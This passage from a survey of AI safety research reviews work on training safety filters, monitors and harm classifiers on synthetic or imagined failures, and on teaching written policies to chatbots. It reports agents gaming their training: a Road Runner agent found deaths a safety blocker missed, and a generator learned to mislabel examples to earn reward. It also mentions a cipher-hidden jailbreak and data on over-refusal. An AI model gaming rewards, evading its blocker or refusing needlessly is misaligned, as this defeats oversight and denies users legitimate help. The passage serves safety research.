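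An earlier Road Runner blocker did much worse. Points were easy to earn on the first level, and the agent could replay it by dying at the right moment. The blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare for a long time. After 16 million frames, the agent started running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote to kill it. The human's examples presumably included nothing like this, and the death rate rose almost to the level without any oversight. Maximising the score had the same effect as searching for situations the blocker handled badly, although the agent had no intention of evading it. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels and retrained the blocker, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

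Penalizing catastrophic actions without blocking them never brought the number of catastrophes to zero. After one agent mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and three in ten. With few recent failures to learn from, it periodically forgot how bad they were. This suggests that a system trained by penalties may need to keep training on failures, imagined or real.

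Human time was the other obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

time = seconds per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or a little over four hours. It was that low only because an untrained agent often tries catastrophic actions. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, only one observation in about 100,000 was a catastrophe, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. Harmful chat messages are rare for different reasons, but their rarity also makes labelling take longer. ReQueST addresses this directly by searching for low-reward trajectories, so the person no longer has to wait for the agent to cause a catastrophe.

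### When every demonstration is safe

Copying a careful expert may not be enough to make an agent safe, so imagined failures may still be needed. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) gives a small example in which copying fails badly. An agent crosses an 8 × 8 grid that contains some unsafe cells, and one move in five goes in a random direction. The agent learns by apprenticeship, which means it infers rewards for the cells that would explain an expert's routes and then maximises those rewards.

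The agent received 10,000 routes that all reached the goal without entering an unsafe cell. The strategy it learned had an 82.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps, compared with 24.6% for the expert's strategy. The rewards it inferred were high at the goal and about equally low everywhere else. As the theory of positive examples would suggest, the safe routes did not distinguish a dangerous cell from a safe one that the expert had no reason to visit.

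Zhou and Li's remedy uses a model checker, a program that calculates the probability that a strategy breaks a formally written rule. If that probability exceeds a chosen limit, the checker produces a counterexample, a set of possible paths into the unsafe cells whose combined probability is above the limit. The learner then searches for rewards that keep its behaviour close to the expert's and far from those paths, and the checker tests the new strategy. The final risk on the grid was 19.0% with a limit of 20%, and 4.2% with a limit of 5%.

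They also tried the method on a standard task in which a moving cart balances a pole for up to 200 steps. The safety rule forbade the pole from leaning more than 20 degrees when the cart was too far to the same side. All 2,000 demonstrations obeyed this rule.

| Training | Calculated chance of breaking the rule | Average steps balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Safe demonstrations only | 49.1% | 165 |
| With counterexamples, limit 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
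| With counterexamples, limit 5% | 0.04% | 83 |
| Safest possible strategy | 0.0% | 8 |

The safest strategy lets the pole drop. The risks in the table are calculated using a model of the task that Zhou and Li built from sampled data, so they are only as accurate as that model. The checker can produce a failure only because someone has already specified exactly which states are unsafe.

The self-driving car company Waymo faced the same problem with far more data. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network on about 60 days of expert driving, which contained no real collisions. They then altered some of the recordings by moving the car up to half a metre along each axis at the midpoint of its path, turning it by up to 60 degrees, and fitting a smooth curve back to the original route. Some of the altered paths hit other vehicles or left the road. They added one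 penalty for how far the car's predicted outline overlapped with other objects and another for how far it left the road.

Synthetic failures help only if the training procedure treats them as something to avoid. In 20 simulated attempts to pass a parked car, the network trained by imitation alone crashed about half the time. So did the versions trained with the altered paths and penalties, probably because they were still learning to imitate the artificial collisions. For the final version, Bansal and colleagues switched off the imitation part of the training for a random half of the examples, leaving only the penalties and related objectives. Crashes fell to two in 20, and some attempts began too fast for any driver to avoid a crash.

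In a second test, the car had to recover after drifting out of its lane. The network trained by imitation alone never recovered, while the final version always did. Yet the imitation-only network predicted the expert's path more accurately on ordinary recordings of expert driving, so testing on safe data alone would have favoured the worse driver. Bansal and colleagues also ran the final network on a real car and report that it behaved as it had in simulation, but they give no failure counts for those drives.

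### Where the model's failures come from

More recent work in robotics also trains agents in imagination, usually with an environment model that learns directly from camera images. Engineers call this a world model. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, used one to stop a robot arm from spilling an open bag of sweets. Their safety filter checks each proposed action and overrides it if a spill is about to become unavoidable. It relies on a safety value *V* for each state *z*:

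*V*(*z*) = min{ℓ(*z*), max over actions of *V*(next state)}

A classifier gives a score, ℓ, which is negative if sweets are already on the table. *V* is the lowest ℓ the robot would get if it acted as safely as possible from then on, so a negative *V* means it can no longer prevent a spill. If the arm has just yanked the bag upward, ℓ may still be positive while *V* is already negative.

The robot learned *V* entirely in imagination, and the filter cut spills by 63.6% when it supervised a badly trained controller. But the world model had learned from 1,300 real recordings, including 150 in which the robot spilled the sweets. The researchers labelled the spills by hand. The robot therefore still relied on real failures, and imagination let it extend them to new situations and recognise them earlier.

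Leaving a region out of the training data can make a safety filter too cautious or not cautious enough. Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model on data from a simulated car that never turned right, and the filter then treated failure as unavoidable wherever only a right turn could prevent it. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) found the second, more dangerous error in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. Their model had never received images of a car entering a forbidden area. When it imagined a car about to enter, it showed the car jumping to a safe place instead, so a filter trained on these imagined outcomes would not detect the danger.

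Seo and colleagues therefore treat uncertainty as a kind of failure. Several networks predict the next state, and the filter avoids actions for which their predictions differ too much. They set the cutoff using only familiar data. In a simple driving task with 1,000 safe trajectories and no failures, the filter reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe states) of 94%. They then ran 1,000 trials of a harder simulation in which a robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack without dropping the top one.

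| Filter | Failed | Ran out of time | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 58% |
| Successful runs only, with unfamiliar states treated as dangerous | 28% | 1% | 71% |
| Labelled failures, with no allowance for uncertainty | 30% | 1% | 68% |
| Labelled failures and uncertainty | 20% | 8% | 72% |

Safe data with a measure of uncertainty worked about as well as labelled failures without one. Combining labelled failures with the uncertainty measure reduced failures further, but the success rate barely changed, so most of the avoided failures became timeouts. Seo and colleagues conclude that successful runs alone are not enough in complex settings. For a test with a real robot and a Jenga tower, they trained on 720 recordings, 90 of which were failures.

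Later work tries to limit the damage from a faulty world model. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a filter that becomes more cautious when the model's recent predictions have been wrong. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) examines why cautious filters refuse safe actions. A world model compresses each camera image into a shorter numerical code, and a safe state and an unsafe one can end up with the same code. The filter can't distinguish them, so it has to refuse some safe actions to block every unsafe one. A separate network trained on safety labels confused the two least often, and its filter refused the fewest safe actions. Labelled failures may therefore help prevent needless refusals as well as accidents.

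### Recognising the danger

Someone still has to judge whether a simulated outcome is a failure. In Rahtz and colleagues' arena, the contractors could see the edge. In a variant of the game, the agent received its reward through the distance between two blocks, and the standard agent pushed them apart to keep its reward permanently high. ReQueST's agent learned to leave the blocks mostly alone because people had marked going near them as bad. Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems may tamper with their rewards in ways that people can't recognise. Reddy and colleagues have a similar worry about long courses of medical treatment, where a person may not be able to tell whether a predicted course is good.

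Bansal and colleagues avoided human labels by using geometry, counting any overlap between two outlines as a collision. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify the danger after training, by choosing an image of the state that the robot should avoid. During training, the filter is trained to treat images from the world model's data as possible dangers, so that data still has to contain something like the state the user chooses.

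These methods are also difficult to apply to chatbots because some imagined examples are themselves dangerous. A developer can safely generate and store thousands of imagined falls, but accurate imagined instructions for making a nerve agent are as dangerous as real ones, unless the example can leave out the crucial details, as the contractors' clips could stop before the edge.

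## Classifier experiments with synthetic and counterfactual examples

A text classifier can be trained on harmful passages that a model writes on request. Developers often mix these with real passages, which makes it hard to tell whether the synthetic text would have been enough alone. A cleaner experiment replaces only the harmful examples in an existing dataset with synthetic ones, trains a classifier on each version of the dataset, and tests both classifiers on the same original cases.

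### Replacing only the harmful examples

In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment on four faults in text from language models: hallucination (inventing facts), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), unfaithfulness (contradicting or going beyond a supplied document) and toxicity. For each fault, they took a public dataset of good and bad answers, kept the good ones, and had a model write new bad answers to the same prompts. They then trained a detector on the good answers and the new bad ones, and tested it on held-out answers from the original dataset. The test answers are not records of actual abuse, and language models wrote many of them, but none came from the method under test.

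The team produced the new answers in two ways. One was to ask a model for a bad answer in the prompt. The other, activation steering, changes the model's internal state as it writes. A language model represents text at each of its layers as a long list of numbers, *h*. The team recorded these numbers for 128 bad and 128 good examples. In the simplest of their four methods, the average for the bad examples minus the average for the good ones gives a steering vector, *v*, which points roughly from good to bad. While the model writes, the program adds a multiple of this vector at every step:

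*h* ← *h* + *λv*

A larger *λ* steers the output more strongly towards the fault. Four methods and seven values of *λ* gave 28 steered datasets for each fault. The table shows the detector's AUROC for each source of bad training answers.

| Fault | Original answers | Prompted answers | Best steered answers | Steered datasets that beat prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 2 of 28 |
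| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 | 8 of 28 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 | 19 of 28 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 | 0 of 28 |

The original answers gave the best detector for all four faults. Steering beat prompting on three of them, closing about half of the gap between prompted and original data for unfaithfulness and about a fifth for sycophancy. However, steering did better than prompting in only 41 of 136 configurations. These included 24 tests on unfaithfulness that steered one layer of the model instead of all of them, 12 of which beat prompting.

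The best steered scores are somewhat too favourable, because each is the highest of 28 test results. A developer would have to choose a setting using separate validation data. Choosing the setting by the validation scores that Deshpande and colleagues report lowers the hallucination result to 0.988, just below prompting, so steering would outperform prompting on only two faults.

Steering also needs harmful examples. The team used 128 to calculate each vector and another 100 to tune the settings, while the training sets they were replacing held between 681 and 1,500. The method can therefore extend a small set of harmful examples but not replace it. It failed on toxicity, where raising *λ* hardly changed a judging model's toxicity ratings.

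The team replaced the original answers with steered ones because the detectors all scored about the same when the two were combined. The original data made up for poor synthetic examples, so good results from a mixed dataset are weak evidence that its synthetic part would work alone.

### Clear violations and varied ones

Making the answers more obviously bad did not make them better training data. With the simplest steering method, the hallucination detector's AUROC was 0.988 at a steering strength of *λ* = 0.4 but only 0.653 at *λ* = 0.7. Stronger steering made the answers more clearly faulty, but also less coherent and more alike.

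Deshpande and colleagues measured how alike the answers in each set were by compressing the set, as in a zip file. Repetitive text shrinks more. By this measure, variety fell as *λ* rose in seven of eight combinations of model and fault. The variety of vocabulary within each answer fell much less, so reading a few answers one at a time would not reveal the problem. A detector trained on a repetitive set can learn the set's stock phrases and then miss faults that people or other models express differently.

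The team suggests choosing settings by the harmonic mean of three scores, each scaled from 0 to 1: success at showing the fault (*s*), coherence (*c*) and diversity (*d*).

harmonic mean = 3 / (1/*s* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*)

One low score pulls the harmonic mean down sharply. If *s* and *c* are both 0.9 but *d* is 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.25, while the ordinary average is 0.63.

Success alone was a misleading predictor of the detector's AUROC, correlating negatively with it for sycophancy (−0.41) and unfaithfulness (−0.57). The harmonic mean correlated positively with AUROC for every fault, but never above 0.49 in the main runs, and coherence alone was a better predictor for unfaithfulness. The experiment gives good evidence that diversity matters and weaker evidence for using the harmonic mean. The 7-billion-parameter generator usually had a higher harmonic mean than the 32-billion-parameter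 model from the same family.

### Checking the labels

Synthetic examples can also be mislabeled. OpenAI's moderation team had people label the self-harm examples that GPT-3 wrote for its classifier.

Mazza and Levi (2026), in *BARRED*, replace the human labellers with a debate between copies of a model. The developer supplies a description of a rule and 10 to 30 unlabelled examples. The process then has four steps:

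1. The model lists ways in which cases can differ, and several possible values for each.
2. The program picks one value and a label at random, and the model writes a borderline case to fit them.
3. One copy of the model, the advocate, defends the intended label before two other copies that act as judges, for up to two rounds.
4. If both judges agree with the label, the case joins the training set. If not, the model revises it in light of their objections, and the program discards it after too many failures.

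One of the rules concerned customers who keep repeating the same message. The model wrote a conversation meant to comply with this rule, in which a customer asked whether adding bets to a combined wager raises the payout, whether it lowers the payout, and whether removing bets lowers it. One judge objected that these were all the same question. The model then replaced one with a question about cashing out early.

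Mazza and Levi generated 1,000 cases for each of four rules and used them to train several small models. The table shows the accuracy of one of these models, GPT-4.1-nano, before and after training, and of GPT-5-mini, the larger model that wrote and judged the training cases.

| Rule | GPT-4.1-nano before training, human-curated test | After training, human-curated test | After training, synthetic test | GPT-5-mini, human-curated test |
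|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle repeated messages correctly | 52% | 96% | 93% | 94% |
| Never reveal employees' locations | 70% | 87% | 98% | 87% |
| Follow the instructions for a research plan | 52% | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Detect health advice | 80% | 89% | 99% | 73% |

The trained model did at least as well as its much larger teacher on every human-curated test. This depended on the debate. On one human-curated test set, accuracy was 85% with the debate, 58% with no checking, and 53% when a single model criticised and revised its own cases.

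For three of the four rules, the synthetic test overstated accuracy by 5 to 11 percentage points, even though a person had verified its labels. The human-curated tests are also partly artificial. The source dataset had only 34 and 22 cases for the two conversation rules, so the researchers added more, and a human annotator created the faulty research plans by inserting errors into good ones. Mazza and Levi didn't train a model on real labelled cases for comparison, so it is unclear how much accuracy they lost by using synthetic data. The rules are also mild. A model will readily write a conversation about betting or flu vaccines, but it may refuse to write a borderline request for help with violence.

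Asking for difficult examples can make labelling errors worse. Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, trained a small classifier on three public datasets, then added 10,000 examples from a generator tuned on difficult cases. The classifier's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, rose from 0.818 to 0.848 on WildGuard, a general safety test, but fell from 0.686 to 0.572 on ToxicChat, which consists of real users' messages to a chatbot. A measure that covers all thresholds improved on ToxicChat, so a badly placed threshold may explain part of the fall.

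The team then used reinforcement learning to reward the generator for examples that the classifier got wrong. The easiest way to earn this reward was to mislabel examples, and the generator soon learned to mark safe text as unsafe and unsafe text as safe. After two rounds, F1 on ToxicChat had fallen to 0.470. The judges in BARRED guard against this failure, because a case counts as difficult only if they uphold its label after the debate.

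### Counterfactual pairs

A classifier can also learn the wrong lesson from correctly labelled examples. Suppose a training set contains this harmful request:

"How can I read my sister's messages without her noticing?"

If the harmless examples are all about cooking and homework, the phrase "without her noticing" appears only in the harmful one. A classifier can get every training example right by looking for that phrase. It will then block someone who wants to plan a surprise party for his sister without her noticing. Researchers call this kind of rule a shortcut.

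Now add a harmless request with nearly the same wording:

"How can I tell if someone reads my sister's messages without her noticing?"

The phrase now appears once in each class, so it no longer predicts the label. To tell the two examples apart, the classifier has to distinguish reading someone's messages from finding out whether another person is reading them. The pair works like −12 and −13 in the integer example, whose labels fixed the boundary.

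*HaloGuard 1.0* traces the method to Kaushik and colleagues, who in 2020 rewrote documents just enough to reverse their labels. Classifiers trained on only the originals or only the rewritten documents failed on the other set. Edited examples therefore work best alongside ordinary ones. Gardner and colleagues used similar edits in test sets to see whether a classifier changes its answer when a small rewording reverses the correct label.

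The HaloGuard team at Astroware AI applied the idea on a large scale to a classifier that checks users' requests. They wrote a policy with 2,940 narrow subcategories and used a model to generate requests for each. Every harmful subcategory has a harmless counterpart that keeps the topic and much of the vocabulary but changes the purpose, for example to history, law, journalism or detection. The counterpart of a request for help with arson might be a fire investigator's question about the traces an accelerant leaves.

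| Type of training request | Share of 1.26 million |
|---|---|
| Harmful | 35.0% |
| Harmless, but close to a harmful category | 47.9% |
| Ordinary harmless | 17.2% |

The two harmless groups address different errors. Near misses teach the classifier to allow legitimate questions about dangerous subjects. Ordinary requests teach it not to treat aggressive language or odd formatting as harmful in themselves. The team also kept both members of each pair in the same data split. Otherwise the classifier could have been trained on a harmful request and tested on its harmless counterpart, which would have made the score hard to interpret.

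For an earlier version, the team translated only the harmful requests into other languages, and the classifier learned the shortcut of treating non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. Translating both sides of each pair reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. In a later multilingual test, the smaller of the two HaloGuard models still wrongly flagged 68.5% of harmless requests in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 16.2% in a group of mostly European languages.

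On seven mainly English benchmarks, the same model had an average F1 of 0.909, compared with 0.870 for the best other open classifier. Its average false positive rate was 4.3%. The benchmarks include real users' messages as well as prompts written for testing, so the results are evidence about more than synthetic text. But the main results include no version trained without the pairs, so they don't show how much the pairs contributed. The generator also imitated the style of real prompts, including some from the training portions of these benchmarks. HaloGuard had its largest leads, of 7 to 8 points, on WildGuard and ToxicChat, which had both supplied such prompts.

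The team reviewed 1,420 of the classifier's apparent errors against its own policy. For requests that the benchmarks called harmful but the classifier allowed, such as "Tell me a joke about men", the team agreed with the classifier 77% of the time. For requests that the benchmarks called harmless but the classifier blocked, the team agreed with the classifier only 3% of the time. A team that applies its own policy will tend to agree with its own classifier, so the second figure is more convincing. Nearly all of the false alarms reviewed were real mistakes, even though the classifier had been trained on more than 600,000 near misses.

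Counterfactual pairs still require harmful examples, since one example in each pair is harmful. Their main benefit is fewer needless refusals. They may also let a developer choose less dangerous harmful examples, because a pair has to show what separates harmful content from harmless content but doesn't need to include a working method for causing harm.

### From one kind of harm to another

If training on one kind of harm also taught a classifier to recognise others, developers could collect examples of only the less dangerous kinds. Martin and Roger (2026) tested a version of this idea in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* They trained a language model on synthetic conversations to detect whether a user wanted help with cyberattacks. Then they gave it records of AI agents at work and asked whether the agents had done anything dangerous that nobody had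 requested.

Training on cyberattack conversations produced 75% as much improvement as training directly on agent records. Training on chemical harm, which is less similar to the agents' work, helped less. Adding cyberattack conversations to a set of agent records also helped, and the results kept improving even at a ratio of 14 to 1.

The same training caused two kinds of error. First, when the model was asked specifically about cyberattacks, it also flagged requests about chemical harm and misinformation. This might be welcome to a developer with no chemical examples, but it is a fault in a classifier that has to enforce a narrow rule. Second, when the model was asked whether the user was French, it still answered yes for harmful conversations. Further training on ordinary instructions largely fixed both errors but slightly reduced accuracy on the original task.

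These results come from synthetic conversations and agents in test environments, so they don't show how well the transfer would work on real misuse. They also measure transfer from cyberattacks to a similar technical setting, which is little evidence of whether a classifier trained on examples of fraud could recognise instructions for a biological weapon.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) studied a related task, using a classifier that labelled examples as harmless, harmful or unfamiliar. The harmless and harmful examples came from existing datasets. For the unfamiliar ones, the team compared training on original examples with training on imitations written by the language model Llama 3. All of the tests used original examples.

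The table shows AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar text when the familiar harm was non-violent unethical behaviour. The second column gives the best result from methods trained without unfamiliar examples.

| Unfamiliar text | No unfamiliar examples | Synthetic examples | Original examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 0.918 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Programming problems | 0.945 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
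| Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 0.720 | 0.846 | 0.945 |
| Discrimination and hate speech | 0.590 | 0.744 | 0.864 |

Synthetic examples worked as well as original ones when the unfamiliar text was obviously different, as mathematics is from a conversation about cheating. When the unfamiliar text was another kind of harm, synthetic examples recovered only a little over half of the benefit. The second case matters more for safety because a classifier most needs good examples at the boundary between similar categories. Abbas and colleagues also generated each synthetic set to resemble a particular kind of unfamiliar text, so a developer who could not predict which kind to expect might get worse results.

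### Synthetic examples as test material

Synthetic text may be a better substitute for real text in tests than in training. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether chatbots will translate, summarise or otherwise process harmful text that a user pastes in. Its main dataset was synthetic, so the researchers checked whether results would differ with real text. They had a model without safety restrictions rewrite 200 harmful posts from the message board 4chan. OpenAI's moderation classifier classified 184 of the rewritten posts as still harmful.

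The researchers gave both versions of these 184 posts to nine chatbots, with nine tasks for each post, and counted the tasks that led to a harmful reply. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 1.90 for real posts and 1.92 for rewritten ones, and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.18 and 3.10. None of the nine chatbots showed a significant difference.

This comparison supports a fairly narrow conclusion. The rewritten posts keep the meaning of real ones, while a model generated the main dataset's entries by answering harmful questions, without using real posts. The comparison also left out the 16 posts that were no longer harmful after rewriting. It measured how chatbots respond to harmful text, not what a classifier learns from it.

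Detectors can perform very differently on the two kinds of text. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, had language models write harmful comments in real Reddit discussions. Each model received an invented user profile, with interests and habits, and a general style of harmful behaviour. The table compares the average accuracy of four detectors on these comments and on several existing datasets.

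| Test material | Source | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CONAN, hate speech | Experts | 94% |
| Qian-Gab, hate speech | Users of the social network Gab | 91% |
| Qian-Reddit, hate speech | Reddit users | 84% |
| CADD, abusive language | Reddit users | 63% |
| Synthetic comments based on CADD's categories | Language models | 31% |
| ELF-HP, trolling | Online users | 29% |
| ELF22, trolling | Online users | 24% |
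| Synthetic trolling | Language models | 14% |

The detectors did much worse on synthetic comments than on human ones of the same general type. The synthetic comments may have been subtler, or some may not have been clearly harmful. Lee and colleagues had five people judge 100 comments, and the majority verdict was right on 96%. But the harmless comments in that test came from models instructed to be helpful, which probably made the harmful ones easier to spot. The human datasets also differ from one another more than the synthetic ones differ from their closest human equivalents, so the type of harm seems to affect difficulty at least as much as who wrote the text.

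### What each kind of dataset covers

Ilin and colleagues describe three ways to build a safety dataset, each of which leaves different gaps: people can write or collect examples and label them by hand, developers can select examples from real use, or a model can generate them.

Testers who write their own attacks can adapt to a model's replies and notice faults that nobody had listed. But they try only the attacks they think of, and a few people can write most of the attacks, as happened in Anthropic's 2022 project.

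Data from real users shows how people phrase things, including the misspellings, slang and half-finished requests that generated text tends to lack. But rare harms are hard to find in it, as OpenAI's moderation team discovered. A company's traffic also comes only from its own customers, whose requests may change when it launches a new product.

A generator can produce examples for every category on a list, including rare ones, and produce new examples when the policy changes, but the data will lack anything the list omits. HaloGuard's policy covers requests for harmful help, so the classifier gives a plain insult a score near zero, and its developers plan a separate set of categories for abusive language. Generated text also tends to be repetitive unless the developer makes it vary. In the Reddit experiment, adding invented profiles and styles of behaviour made the comments more varied and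 raised the share that judging models labelled harmful from 90.4% to 96.8%.

Synthetic examples generated from an existing collection may not cover the kinds of harm missing from it. Ilin and colleagues tested their classifier on OpenAI's public moderation dataset, where it reached an F1 of 0.595, compared with 0.814 for the best earlier result. They suspect the dataset contains kinds of harm that their training data didn't cover. Adding the 10,000 synthetic examples to that training data raised the score by just 0.02, probably because the generator had learned from the same incomplete data.

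## Experiments that replace examples with written rules

Models generated HaloGuard's 1.26 million training requests and BARRED's debated cases from written policies. A model that can turn a policy into examples might also be able to apply the policy directly. Since 2022, developers have tried this with chatbots, harm reward models and harm classifiers. Written rules have replaced most human judgments of harm, but less of the harmful text. Most of these methods still need harmful requests, and some have a model write harmful answers on purpose.

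### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained a chatbot at Anthropic on crowdworkers' judgments of helpfulness, but replaced every human judgment of harm with a short list of written principles, which they called a constitution. The first stage turns harmful answers into harmless ones:

1. A helpful-only model answers a prompt that someone wrote to provoke it, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. Its first draft is usually harmful. In this case it recommended a (fictional) hacking app.
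2. The same model, following one of 16 principles, criticises the draft.
3. It rewrites the draft to remove the faults, here by advising against the break-in.
4. The program repeats the criticism and rewriting with other principles, picked at random, until it has four revisions.
5. A pretrained model then trains on the prompts and revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

Large models did about as well when the team asked for a revision without first asking for a critique, and many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated.

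The second stage builds a harm reward model. The chatbot from the first stage writes two answers to each prompt, and another model reads them as options A and B, together with a principle for choosing the less harmful one. The probabilities this model assigns to A and B become the label, so if it gives A 80%, the reward model learns an 80% preference for A. The reward model trains on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and its score then guides reinforcement learning in the usual way.

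Crowdworkers found the resulting chatbot less harmful than one trained on human harm labels. The comparison probably favours the new method somewhat, because these crowdworkers were told to prefer answers that explained the chatbot's objections over evasive ones, while the workers who produced the older labels had probably rewarded evasion. After too much training, the new chatbot became harsh or added stock reassurances to its answers to hostile prompts.

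Nobody labelled harmful answers to train this system, but training still required hostile prompts. People had written 42,496 of them, about 6% of the total, during Anthropic's red-teaming work. A pretrained model, prompted with examples, wrote another 140,335 for the first stage and 491,142 more for reinforcement learning. The helpful-only model had to answer all 182,831 first-stage prompts, so the project probably produced far more harmful text than the 38,961 attacks in the company's published dataset contain. Constitutional AI therefore still generates harmful answers, though a developer could delete them after revision because the finished chatbot trained only on the revised versions.

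### Rule-based rewards

A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves the model to decide what counts as harm. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, considered this too loose for a commercial product. They broke OpenAI's policy into propositions that are true or false of an answer, such as that it contains a short apology or that it criticises the user. Rules then rank answers by which combination of propositions is true of them. For a forbidden request, a plain refusal ranks above a judgmental one, which ranks above an answer that complies.

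A language model, the grader, estimates the probability *φ* that each proposition is true. The training reward adds these probabilities, each multiplied by a weight *w*, to the score from an ordinary helpfulness reward model:

total reward = helpfulness reward + *w*₁*φ*₁ + *w*₂*φ*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*φ*ₙ

To find the weights, the program takes pairs of answers in which the rules rank *a* above *b*, and minimises the average of

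max(0, 1 + reward of *b* − reward of *a*)

Suppose the helpfulness model scores a bomb recipe at 2.0 and a refusal at 0.5. Without the rules, the penalty for this pair is 1 + 2.0 − 0.5 = 2.5. The penalty reaches zero only when the weighted propositions add at least 2.5 more to the refusal's score than to the recipe's. Each type of response has around 20 weights, so a laptop can fit them in a couple of minutes.

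The table compares the largest models from the experiment. The first two columns of results come from human evaluation and the last from automatic grading of answers to 790 unsafe prompts from real users.

| Training | Answers free of unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | Harmonic mean of the two | Safe answers to real users' unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 69.3% |
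| Human harm labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 99.8% |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 96.0% |

The model trained with rules had a better combined score because it made far fewer needless refusals, but it was worse at avoiding unsafe answers. On the real users' prompts, it gave an unsafe answer about 4% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the model trained on human labels. Two other automatic graders also rated the human-label model safer, by 3 to 4 percentage points. A developer worried mainly about rare, severe harm could reasonably prefer human labels based on this table.

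The first model trained on the human labels refused every safe request in the evaluation. Only a third of the safe prompts in its data came with a refusal that annotators had marked as bad, so the reward model learned that refusals were nearly always good. Mu and colleagues had to add bad refusals by hand to get a usable baseline. With rules, the grader penalises a refusal of a safe request as soon as the model produces one.

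The method's savings were in human labour. Researchers labelled only 518 answers, which they used to tune the grader's instructions. An automatic search found the 6,700 training conversations using a moderation classifier much like the one Markov and colleagues built, so the method still relied indirectly on labelled harmful text. The fitting also needed bad answers to rank last, so the team had a helpful-only model write an answer with the forbidden content for each request that called for a firm refusal. The training set had about 2,500 such requests, which implies a similar number of deliberately harmful answers. Fewer would probably have sufficed, since about 300 prompts per category were enough to fit the weights well.

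### Teaching the policy itself

In both methods, the rules only determine labels or rewards, and the chatbot has to learn the policy from those labels or rewards. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the text of the policy to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI used this method for its o1 model.

Training starts with a model that has learned to be helpful from data with no safety content. The developer gives the model prompts from known categories of harm, each with the policy for its category, and the model reasons about the policy before answering. A reward model, also given the policy, filters out poor results. The developer then removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the relevant rules without being shown them. Next, the developer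 applies reinforcement learning with the same reward model. In one published example, a user hides a request for untraceable payments in a letter-substitution cipher. The model decodes it, recalls the rule against helping people evade the police, and refuses.

OpenAI reports that o1 resisted attacks better than GPT-4o and rival models of the time, while also refusing fewer harmless requests. The training used no human-labelled answers, but it did need harmful prompts sorted by category. The method doesn't require harmful answers, though a model without safety training will presumably write some, which the filter then removes.

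By October 2025, OpenAI had moved beyond experiments and was teaching its policies directly to its main reasoning models. The reward it used to train GPT-5 also based its safety score on a written policy. *STAR-1* (2025) provides an open version of this method. It sorts harmful instructions into eight categories, each with its own written policy, and has a model produce reasoning and an answer for each instruction.

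The human-written attacks have started to go as well. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, begin with nothing but a policy, which they give to a strong language model with instructions to write requests that would violate it. They then use two copies of the model they want to train. The teacher can see the policy and the student can't. For each request, the program compares how natural the two copies' answers seem to the student:

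score = student's average log-probability for its own answer − its average log-probability for the teacher's answer

If these averages are −0.5 and −2.0, the score is 1.5. A high score means the policy would change the student's behaviour a lot, so the program keeps the requests with the highest scores. The student then answers these requests, and training moves its probabilities at each word toward the teacher's.

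Across four sets of harmful requests, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave unsafe answers 31.5% of the time on average. Adding the policy to its prompt reduced this to 19.3%, and training with PolicyAlign reduced it to 7.0% without the policy in the prompt. The trained model also answered slightly fewer harmless requests that sound alarming, 88.8% instead of 94.4%. The main comparisons are between training methods, so these results don't show whether human-written attacks would have worked better than model-written ones.

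The table sets out what each method needed.

| Method | Harmful requests | Harmful answers | Human judgments of harm used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | 42,496 from people, the rest from a model | First drafts, on purpose | None |
| Rule-based rewards | Found with a moderation classifier | About 2,500, on purpose | 518 labelled answers |
| Deliberative alignment | Sorted by category of harm | Only as failed attempts | None on answers |
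| PolicyAlign | All from a model | Only as failed attempts | None |

Harmful requests appear in every row, but they are often much less dangerous than answers. A reader learns nothing useful from "How do I make a nerve agent?", for example. The last two methods can therefore avoid most of the risk of a leak, although this isn't guaranteed, because a capable model's failed attempt may contain real instructions.

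### Classifiers that read a policy

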